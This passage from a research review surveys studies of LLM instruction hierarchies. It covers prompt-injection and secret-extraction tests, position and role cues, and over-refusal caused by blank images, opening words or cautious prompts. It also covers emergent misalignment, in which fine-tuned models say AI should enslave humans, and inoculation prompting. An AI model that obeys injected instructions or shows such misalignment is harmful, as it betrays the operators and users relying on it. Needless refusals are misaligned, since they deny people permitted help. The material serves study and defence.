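A second cue appears to be how close the task instruction is to the start of the input. The researchers lengthened the system prompt with general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant". Adding them after the task instruction had a fairly small effect, but adding them before it often led the model to follow the user instead. In a simplified test, the model had to say whether the user's message contained a password, while the message tried to elicit a different word. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% with the first insertions.

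Those sentences added meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues ran two more tests that changed only the distance. In one, they inserted blank filler. In the other, they left the text unchanged but raised the numbers the network uses to place the task's tokens in the sequence. In both tests, the system prompt's instruction had less influence the farther it was from the start. They concluded that the model gave special authority to the first few words and treated everything after them alike, whether it came from the operator or the user. An operator could cause this failure by opening the system prompt with some background about the company.

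### Swapped examples and a gap in the numbering

Wang and colleagues suspect that the role markers are too weak a signal. Pretrained models are good at singling out the first tokens of a text, whereas role markers are rare in pretraining data. This hypothesis fits the earlier two-factor example, in which the cue with the larger starting weight supplied nearly all of the prediction.

Training the markers' own representations helped only slightly. Adding examples with general sentences before the task reduced the distance problem, but the researchers expect new shortcuts to keep appearing under this approach. They prefer to strengthen the difference between the roles by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user tokens. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. The best d on the initial data was 512 for Llama and 256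 for Gemma 2, the other model they tested.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that the Llama model handled correctly. The test sets come from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick an assistant that guards a secret.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | With swapped examples | With position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
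| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

The gap improved three of the four results, but swapped examples did at least as well on all four. The two methods also work together, since among models trained with swapped examples, those with the gap performed best when general sentences came before the task. The gap lowered accuracy on ordinary password checks only slightly, from 98% to between 96 and 97%.

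The gap makes position a more reliable sign of role, because the position numbers now jump exactly where the user's message begins. It does not ensure that the model reads the role markers.

### Position inside the network

*The Illusion of Role Separation* inferred the position cue from outputs. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for it in the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They placed the same passages of neutral text, at the same positions, inside different role markers and trained a probe to predict the role from the activations. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

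They then removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens in. The probe put the probability of being system text at nearly 100% for unmarked text at the very start, but at about 5% for the real system prompt, similar to the unmarked text just before it. The markers must leave some trace, or the probe could not have learned to recognise them, but position had a much stronger effect.

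A system prompt in the middle of a shuffled conversation is an unusual input, and only one model was tested. But the probe's readings also helped predict behaviour. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of the "system" and "user" readings predicted with an AUC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction. Text length alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

### WhoWins: the same text in different places

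Most tests of the hierarchy change several things at once, because a system prompt differs from a user message in position, role and often wording. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these factors with WhoWins, a benchmark released in October 2026. It has 1,080 scenarios with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the fields of a data file. The instructions come from an operator, a repository's configuration, a user, a tool result and a saved note. The benchmark changes each instruction's position, role or label while keeping its text fixed.

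The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies. The table gives the range within each family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

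| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

When one message contained two conflicting instructions, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of replies, depending on the configuration. Putting the same instructions in separate messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points, to between 23 and 63%. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message can therefore give the opposite result from one that separates them.

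The model families also treated the operator's policy differently. Qwen 3 mostly followed whichever message came later, so it usually didn't follow an operator's policy given at the start. The gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained them to rank developer messages above user messages. But these results exclude replies that took no action. When Laddha and colleagues counted all usable replies, the share that followed the operator's policy fell from 76% to 51% for the larger gpt-oss model and from 63% to 35% for the smaller one. The comparable figure for the largest Qwen 3.5 model was about 30%.

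#### Real role or text label

To isolate the effect of role, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line first in the conversation, either as a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message with the same text and the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the line less often when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. If they ranked instructions by role, they should have followed it more often.

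The drop may come from the tool descriptions rather than from the system role itself. In these tasks, the chat software writes the tool descriptions into the system or developer part of the input, so a real system message sits beside them, while the labelled version comes after them. In formatting tasks, which offered no task tools, none of the 26 configurations showed the drop. For gpt-oss, the real role raised the operator's success in formatting tasks by 11 to 14 points.

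The clearest evidence that a model can use the role comes from tests that placed the operator's line last. Both gpt-oss models followed that line over the conflicting one 88% of the time when it was a real developer message, but only 54 to 63% of the time when it was labelled text in a user message. The wording and order were the same in both cases, so the role made a difference.

WhoWins uses mostly one-line instructions written by an AI model. When the researchers embedded the instructions in realistic text, the gpt-oss models followed the operator's first line 15 to 30 points less often. The model families also differ in more than their training.

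### Neglect of the system prompt

Earlier studies had found that models often fail to follow the system prompt when another instruction conflicts with it. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 to 70.0 when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with the main one, and the best open model scored only 48. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who wants fewer than five. The models followed single constraints 75 to 91% of the time, but in conflicts they followed the system prompt's constraint only 10 to 46% of the time on average.

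The models' default preferences explained part of this. When both constraints were in the user's message and neither had stated priority, all six models preferred lower case to capitals and answers of at least ten sentences to answers of fewer than five. Stating the priority explicitly helped more than relying on the message's role. When Geng and colleagues labelled the two constraints and stated in the system prompt which had priority, Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rose from 14% to 76%. It rose to 80% when they put that statement in the user's message instead.

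*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of newer models, whose overall compliance ranged from 33 to 98%. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 85% of tests, and the user over text from a tool in 70%. Models therefore don't inevitably neglect the system prompt, and many current ones follow it in most direct conflicts.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tried to measure what the system role itself contributes. They compared how often a model followed the system prompt when it conflicted with the user message and how the model behaved when the same two instructions shared a user message. Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt 45 points more often than its shared-message behaviour predicted, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often, a pattern they call "anti-hierarchy". In WhoWins,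 the first of two lines loses much of its advantage when the lines are in separate messages, even if both messages come from the user, so a negative result like Llama's may partly reflect the split between messages.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of its conflicts with the user turn. A probe of the model's activations before it replied predicted which one it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the conflict type and phrasing alone. Shifting the activations in a chosen direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on a subset of four conflicts. The model therefore had an internal signal that could change the outcome, although the experiment does not show that the signal represents the roles themselves.

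A long conversation can also make a model less likely to follow the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that required English and a final user message that asked for French. The model kept to English 62% of the time when one harmless exchange came in between, but never when there were eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly.

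Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three ways a model can fail when instructions conflict. It may overlook an instruction, identify both but prioritize the wrong one, or decide correctly in its reasoning but still write a reply that breaks the rule. When formatting rules conflicted, Qwen3.6-35B mostly prioritized the wrong instruction in short conversations and increasingly overlooked an instruction in long ones. Only prioritizing the wrong instruction is clearly a problem with ranking roles. A compliance score does not distinguish these failures, so a low score alone is weak evidence that a model cannot tell the roles apart.

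Training may also contribute to neglect, since a system prompt that never varies during fine-tuning gives a model no reason to read it.

### Too much deference

A model can also learn to protect the system prompt by ignoring legitimate user requests. The simplest way to resist every override is never to follow lower-ranked instructions, which would make a general assistant useless. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues included lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones in their training data. Their model still did worse than the baseline on two of their over-refusal tests, which used harmless questions about the system prompt and harmless requests that looked like attacks.

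Guo and colleagues describe over-refusal as a common failure of hierarchy training and give the example of a model that learns to refuse whenever it sees a password. The model would pass any test in which the system prompt says to keep the password secret, so it would appear to follow the prompt. But it would wrongly refuse a user who asked for the password when the prompt said it was not confidential, because the model is reacting to the topic and ignoring the prompt. Over-refusal therefore does not always come from relying too much on the operator's instructions.

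Their remedy was to train on varied tasks, including harmless requests that look forbidden, where refusing earns no reward. This raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on harmless requests similar to those in training rose from 79% to 100%, but on a separate set it fell from 91% to 90%. Its score for response style, meant to reflect users' preferences, fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training evidently avoided a general increase in refusals, but it made the model somewhat worse for ordinary use.

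The swapped examples in *The Illusion of Role Separation* carry a related risk. Wang and colleagues deliberately studied only tasks in which the user's message is data, so the correct policy was to ignore every instruction in it. That suits a translation service, where "Reply in one word" is text to translate, but in a general assistant it is a legitimate request. Their results show that a model can learn to ignore all of the user's instructions, which is easier than learning which ones to follow.

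The evidence that models neglect the system prompt is broader than the evidence that they defer to it too much. The former comes from tests of dozens of models in which system and user instructions directly conflict, while the latter comes mainly from tests that accompany hierarchy training.

### When position is a reasonable cue

The system prompt comes first in ordinary conversations, and the Qwen 3.5 chat format rejects one placed anywhere else. A model that gives authority to the opening text will therefore usually give it to the operator. This reliance on position is a shortcut if it fails after a change that should make no difference. The models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned failed in this way when the system prompt opened with a general sentence.

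Preferring the later message is often sensible, as when a user asks for a blue chart and then for a green one instead. Laddha and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen 3, whose preference for the later line was 17 to 29 points weaker when both lines came before the task. They suggest that the model may treat a line after the task as a correction. This preference is a fault when the earlier line is an operator's policy and the later one comes from someone without the authority to change it. Whether it is a fault in a particular product depends on the ranking the developer intended, which was missing from most WhoWins prompts.

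The preference for the first line within a message is harder to justify, because a reader would normally treat a later contradiction as a correction or ask what the writer meant. The models seldom asked, and when they followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, by the researchers' keyword count. A user would therefore rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

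## Refusals that depend on the form of a request

Whether a model refuses should depend on what a person asks for. Attaching a holiday photograph to a harmless question about how burglars choose houses doesn't make it more dangerous, and a harmful request is still as harmful when the answer is a set of coordinates instead of a sentence. Researchers can test whether a model's refusals depend on form by varying the form of a request while keeping its content fixed. The output should stay the same because the correct response does, unlike in a swap test, where the correct answer changes and the output should change with it.

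### A blank image with the same words

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, isolated one such change of form, the addition of an image. They sent each prompt to a model twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white image. The text was identical down to the byte, and every prompt in a condition came with the same image file. The image therefore couldn't carry information about any particular request, so a model that judged only the request would refuse equally often with or without it.

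The main experiment tested four hosted models, which companies offer as online services, on three sets of 100 harmless prompts. The neutral set contained everyday instructions. The borderline set contained prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and the third set covered the same topics as a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused, without and with the blank image.

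| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Harmless, on harmful topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

On borderline prompts, refusals rose by 23 to 51 percentage points for three of the models and did not rise for the fourth. Refusals of neutral prompts barely changed, except with Flash-Lite. The borderline prompts all came from two topics, deception and harassment, because the source file was sorted by category. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 prompts from ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. The increases were slightly larger, at 52, 36 and 35 points, and refusals rose in every topic for all three models.

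This looks like a lower threshold for refusing. Suppose a model gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses anything above 0.7. If an attached image lowers the threshold to 0.4, the model still answers a request for a cake recipe, which scores 0.02, but now refuses a harmless question about how phishing works, which scores 0.5. This is closer to the reverse of single-channel reliance, because the wording still matters but an image with nothing in it changes a decision that the text should settle.

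Another AI model, GPT-5 mini, decided which responses were refusals, and it might have misclassified responses to images because of their style. When a Google model rescored the 300-prompt test, the increases were 57, 34 and 35 points. On 100 human-labelled responses from a related experiment, GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by 3.8 points more with images than without, with a 95% interval from −8 to +16. An error of 16 points couldn't explain the largest increases, but it could account for much of a 23-point increase.

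### Length, wording and hosting

An image also makes the input longer, and the added length might itself cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. The model refused 54% of the borderline prompts when they were given as plain text. Adding a large white image, which took 2,306 tokens, raised the refusal rate to 86%. Adding 2,310 tokens of neutral filler text instead left the rate at 54%, and shorter filler lowered it slightly.

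To test whether the model was responding to the idea of an image, which text can also convey, the researchers wrote a system message that mentioned an image but was true whether or not one was attached. With this message in both conditions, attaching the blank image raised the refusal rate from 59% to 79%, and no prompt that was refused without the image was answered with it.

A third possibility is that a company's moderation software causes the refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B ran without such software, yet its refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in three runs. Moderation software is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may still contribute in the hosted models. The researchers also ran another open model, Gemma 3 12B, both through a commercial host and on their own machines, and its refusal rates differed by at most three points between the two. This comparison is a weak check on the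 larger effects, because the blank image raised Gemma's refusals by only seven points in either setting.

### Models that did not become stricter

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral 12B refused borderline prompts about equally often with and without the image, and the seven-point rise for InternVL3-8B could have been chance. Within the Qwen family, the increase was 8 points for the oldest of three generations, 1 for the next and 28 for the newest. Each release changed the image encoder and the pretraining data as well as the safety training, so this comparison can't show what caused the differences. The researchers picked Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it showed the largest effect among five open models. Repeated runs make a fluke unlikely, but the researchers ran the controls for length and wording only on this model.

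Two open models carried out more harmful requests when the blank image was attached. The share rose from 48% to 81% for Pixtral 12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. An earlier paper, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), describes how adding an image shifts a model's activations so that the model treats unsafe inputs as safer than they are. An attached image can therefore make refusals more or less common, depending on the model.

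### What the extra refusals prevent

A lower threshold should also stop some harmful answers, and on the hosted models it did. Zhang and colleagues used harmful prompts from the same benchmark as the borderline ones. With the blank image, the share that produced a harmful answer fell from 18% to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini, though the last drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell only from 14% to 13%. Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no room to improve, since it answered only 2% of the harmful prompts without an image, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts still rose by 29 percentage points with the blank image.

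Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each harmful answer would be. If a share π of requests is harmful, the image pays for itself only if one harmful answer is at least k times as bad as one needless refusal:

k = [(1 − π) / π] × (rise in harmless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

If 1% of 10,000 requests resembling the benchmark prompts were harmful, attaching an image to each request would add about 5,050 needless refusals (51% of 9,900) and prevent 18 harmful answers (18% of 100), based on the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benefit would outweigh the harm only if one harmful answer were more than about 280 times as bad as one needless refusal. That might well be true of instructions for making a weapon, but not of a rude joke.

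### Could an attached image be a sensible warning sign?

People may attach images more often when a request is sensitive. If so, even a blank image is weak evidence of risk, and a model could reasonably consider it when the text is hard to judge. Banks similarly check payments from new devices more closely, though the device doesn't indicate what the payment is for.

Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often images accompany harmful requests in real use. Instead, they tested a prediction. If a model were responding sensibly to the mere presence of an image, any uninformative image should have the same effect. On several models, it didn't:

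- **Colour:** with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black canvas led to 22 points more refusals than a white one of the same size.
- **Size:** with Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest white canvas led to 16 points more refusals than the smallest.
- **Content:** a picture of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape led to 30 points more refusals than a blank image of the same shape with Flash-Lite, and 28 points more with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

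None of these properties makes a request more dangerous. Similarly, a bank that checked payments from black phones more closely than payments from white ones would be using a poor measure of risk, even if new phones were riskier.

A sensible warning sign should also stop mattering once it has an innocent explanation. The researchers added a system message stating that the image was a fixed placeholder and should be ignored. Where the blank image had increased refusals by 23 to 54 points, the message reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points. The blank image alone hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the message raised its refusals from 15% to 47%. In further tests of that model without an image, a system message that only said to respond to the text raised refusals from 14% to 24%. Adding that any attached file was a placeholder to be disregarded raised them to 40%.

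The evidence against the sensible reading varies by model, however. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate stayed within an 8-point range across all the images in the main comparison, as the sensible reading predicts. Colour affected Flash-Lite's refusals but hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's, and size had a clear effect only on Qwen3-VL-8B.

The two explanations are also compatible. If images often accompanied risky requests in the training data, a model could have learned to associate images with risk. It might then respond more strongly to images that resemble those it was trained on, which would make colour and size matter. The tests show that the learned rule is a poor guide to risk on some models, but they do not rule out a real association between images and risk in the training data.

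A black-box study, which observes only inputs and outputs, can't show whether the rule came from safety training, the image encoder or the pretraining data. Distinguishing between these would require the training data, or versions of one model saved before and after safety training.

### Opening words in safety datasets

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined VLGuard and SPA-VL, two public datasets widely used to make VLMs safer. VLGuard pairs images with safe queries that receive ordinary answers and unsafe queries that receive refusals. More than 80% of the safe queries began with the same word, and another word appeared at the start of unsafe queries only. A model could therefore do well in training by learning which opening words go with a refusal, while neglecting the rest of the query and the image.

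The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, before and after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers to unsafe queries from 64% to 0.2%. The fine-tuned model refused only 4% of safe queries, so the training was a success by the usual measures. The researchers then reworded the safe queries to start with a word that the dataset associated with refusal, and the fine-tuned model's refusal rate rose to 92%. The original model still refused only 0.4% of them, so the rewording had not made the queries objectionable, and fine-tuning had created the response to the opening word. When the researchers masked that word, the probability of refusal fell.

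Rewording unsafe queries also makes the fine-tuned model less likely to refuse them, so its low rate of harmful answers made it look safer than it was. The shortcut is in the text channel, but it leaves the image with little influence. In the over-refusal test, changing the opening of the question produced a refusal nine times out of ten, even though the image was harmless and the meaning of the question stayed the same.

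The same thing happens without images. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training requests and kept the rest of the wording. After safety training on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these harmless versions, up from 4% before the training. The rate fell to 45% as the wording moved further from the original. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that stock refusal phrases contribute to the problem because training repeatedly pairs them with superficial features of harmful prompts.

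One remedy is to train the model to give ordinary answers to harmless requests that contain the suspect wording. Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless requests built from that wording in place of about 22,000 general ones. The model then refused 1% of school mathematics problems, down from 96%. It also became somewhat less safe, answering 8% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1%.

### Unlearning instead of refusal training

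Chen and colleagues tried a remedy that does not use refusals as targets. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. They adapted two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal representation of unsafe material towards a random vector:

loss = E[‖M(x) − c·v‖²]

M(x) is the activation in a middle layer for unsafe input x, v is a fixed random vector, and c sets its length. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead penalises the model when its predictions on unsafe inputs stay close to those of the original model. Both methods also train on ordinary examples to preserve general abilities. Since no unsafe query is paired with a refusal, the training does not push the model to connect an opening word with refusing.

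The table compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns of results are percentages of VLGuard queries, and the last is accuracy on VQA v2, the question-answering dataset described earlier.

| Version | Harmful answers to unsafe queries | Refusals of safe queries | Refusals after rewording | VQA v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
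| NPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 77.3 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 77.0 |

Unlearning greatly reduced over-refusal and made the models' safety more robust to rewording. Average accuracy across four question-answering benchmarks fell by 0.7 points with NPO and 1.2 points with RMU.

However, an unlearned model often gives an irrelevant answer to an unsafe query instead of refusing. With RMU, 94% of the responses to unsafe queries were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals. With NPO, 46% were irrelevant and 51% were refusals. An irrelevant answer prevents harm, but it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined or why. The over-refusal figures count only explicit refusals, so the table would not show if RMU also led the model to give irrelevant answers to harmless reworded questions. The small loss of accuracy on other benchmarks suggests that such answers are not common in general, but those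 benchmarks did not use the reworded questions.

### When the answer is a location

The output's form can matter as much as the input's. Many VLMs can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image, a task called visual grounding. A robot or a program that operates a computer can then act on that location directly.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one required an answer in words and the other a location. One question asks which people in a street scene use drugs. The picture gives no evidence of this, so any choice relies on a stereotype. A model that objected in words drew a box around some of the people when asked for a location. The table gives average refusal rates for five models, in per cent.

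| Kind of request | Pairs | Answer in words | Answer as a location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9 | 19.4 |
| Social bias | 14,578 | 75.9 | 16.7 |
| Physical danger around robots | 164 | 43.8 | 12.7 |

Refusal rates were therefore 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the answer was a location, and the drop occurred for every model on every kind of request. The gap was smallest for VisionReasoner-7B on physical danger (20% refused when answering in words, 3% when answering with a location) and largest for the same model on social bias (86% and 0.6%). The true gap is probably larger, because the scoring counted marking a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, even if the model had just failed to find the right one.

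A model asked for coordinates has no obvious way to decline. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers added a system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests and let them return dummy coordinates when refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on physical danger rose from 40% to 73%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's on social bias fell from 15% to 12%. All four models that could take a system prompt still refused location requests less often than requests for an answer in words.

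VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In social bias cases, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet its final answer marked someone over 99% of the time. Failure to identify the problem therefore can't explain most of these errors.

The training data offer a better explanation. Safety training usually teaches refusals in words, while training on locations teaches a model to return coordinates. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on safety examples that were all answered in words, plus 1,548 ordinary location tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful location requests fell from 5–15% to 0–3%. Because all of its location examples had ended in coordinates, the model may have learned to treat a request for a location as a cue to comply.

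Safety examples in location form worked much better. With those alone, the model refused 71 to 94% of harmful location requests and 85 to 96% of the versions answered in words. The comparison isn't quite even, because there were 100 safety examples in location form and only 20 in words, though those 20 did raise refusals in words for two of the three kinds of request.

Training on the full mixture, which used both forms, raised refusals of location requests from 10% to 97% for direct harm and from 5% to 69% for physical danger, which was absent from the training data. The model's ability to locate ordinary objects hardly changed, but its refusals of harmless requests on a separate benchmark rose from 15% to 25%.

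Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) report in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two small open models almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, including ones they often refused in open-ended form, so safety scores from such tests mainly measure knowledge.

### When an instruction to be cautious hides a visible answer

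Safety instructions can also make a model withhold answers to harmless questions. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three open VLMs on the same images and everyday questions under two instructions. One was to answer concisely. The other, which concerned uncertainty rather than harm, was to be safe and cautious, answer only when the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise say that the answer could not be determined.

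Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the first instruction. Under the second, it abstained on 32% of questions from VQA v2, 28% from GQA and 56% from POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. Phi-3-Vision's rates rose from 4–7% to 36–44%, while LLaVA-1.6 abstained on at most 13%. When asked where a bus was, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "On the street" under the first instruction and "Not visible" under the second.

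Some of these abstentions may be "no" answers. The researchers identified abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible", but that is also a reasonable way to say no to a question like "Is there a car in the image?" This could inflate the abstention rate on POPE in particular.

To find out whether the models were still using the image when they abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the score, or logit, of the first token of the response:

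V = z(original image) − z(blurred image)

The responses still depended on the image, although its influence weakened in the deeper layers of two of the models. This shows that the image affected the decision to abstain, but not that the models had the correct answer available.

To test that more directly, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they found the direction in the model's activations that separated abstentions from answers, then subtracted it while the model ran under the cautious instruction. On VQA v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5, so the model could have answered most of those questions correctly. On POPE, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. Guessing would do about as well on POPE's yes-or-no questions, so many of those abstentions may have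 been justified.

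## Behaviour tied to the context it was trained in

A behaviour is conditionalised when a model shows it much more strongly when a cue from training is present than in varied contexts without that cue. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer in capital letters and puts the same system prompt before every example. The model may then write in capitals with that prompt and in ordinary text without it. Testing the model without the prompt would suggest that it had learned nothing.

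The cue that triggers the behaviour may be a whole input channel or something inside one. If a system prompt brings out the behaviour whatever the user writes, the cue is a whole channel, and an experimenter can detect it by changing the system prompt while keeping the user's message the same. Cues inside a channel include a topic, a format, or the opening words that set off refusals in vision-language models. To detect these, the experimenter has to rewrite the message itself.

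### How a fixed prompt becomes a switch

A simpler version of the earlier gradient calculation shows how this can happen. Let g be a model's general tendency towards a behaviour, and c the extra tendency it has under one particular system prompt. The behaviour has strength g + c with the prompt and g without it. If every training example includes the prompt and shows the behaviour at full strength, 1, the squared loss is ½(1 − g − c)². The loss has the same slope in g and c, so gradient descent from zero raises both equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The behaviour then appears at half strength without the prompt, and training doesn't correct this because every example includes the prompt.

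Now suppose the prompt asks for the behaviour and already produces it at strength 0.8 before training. Training has to supply only the missing 0.2, and it adds 0.1 to each tendency. The behaviour reaches full strength with the prompt but only 0.1 without it.

Varying the prompt has the opposite effect. If n unrelated prompts each cover an equal share of the examples, each prompt's c learns from 1/n of the data while g learns from all of it, so g gains n times as much as each c.

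| System prompt in training | Strength with the prompt | Strength without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 1.00 |
| One irrelevant prompt | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nine irrelevant prompts | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One prompt that asks for the behaviour | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Nine prompts that ask for it | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Real prompts share words and meanings, so the table indicates only the direction of each effect.

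### Safety and the prompt template

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, an open model with safety training, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which contain nothing harmful. They trained one version with the safety system prompt that Meta recommends and one without it, then tested each version with and without the prompt. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the highest harm rating.

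| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in testing | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | no | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Not fine-tuned | yes | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| no | no | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| no | yes | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| yes | no | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| yes | yes | 33.5 | 18.1 |

The model trained with the safety prompt gave more harmful answers when the prompt was present than when it was absent. A likely reason is that the mathematics examples had taught it to comply with whatever followed that prompt. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards, which kept most of the gain in mathematics. Changing the template after fine-tuning does not always help, though. A model trained on a plain chat template gave harmful answers to 20.5% of requests under another common template, compared with 11.0% under its own.

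The same study found a cue within the user's message, in addition to the whole-channel cue of the system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 harmful requests in the style of GSM8K problems. The original model resisted almost all of them, while the fine-tuned model often complied, even when its training data had included refusals of ordinary harmful requests. Adding the safety prompt only at test time greatly reduced this failure.

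### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but no warning about them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The same fine-tuning produced a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

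Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither, it seemed, did models trained on the same flawed code when a user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues inferred that misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal. If nobody asked for flawed code, its author is most likely malicious, and the model becomes more like that author in general.

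Emergent misalignment also depended on format from the start. Models trained on number sequences full of figures with bad associations, such as 666, gave the most misaligned answers when a question had the same structure as the training prompts. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. These are cues inside a channel, since the questions themselves were the same.

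### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting as a remedy in October 2025. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, in the hope that the model will not show it when not asked. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

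They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task, but their misalignment on other questions almost disappeared.

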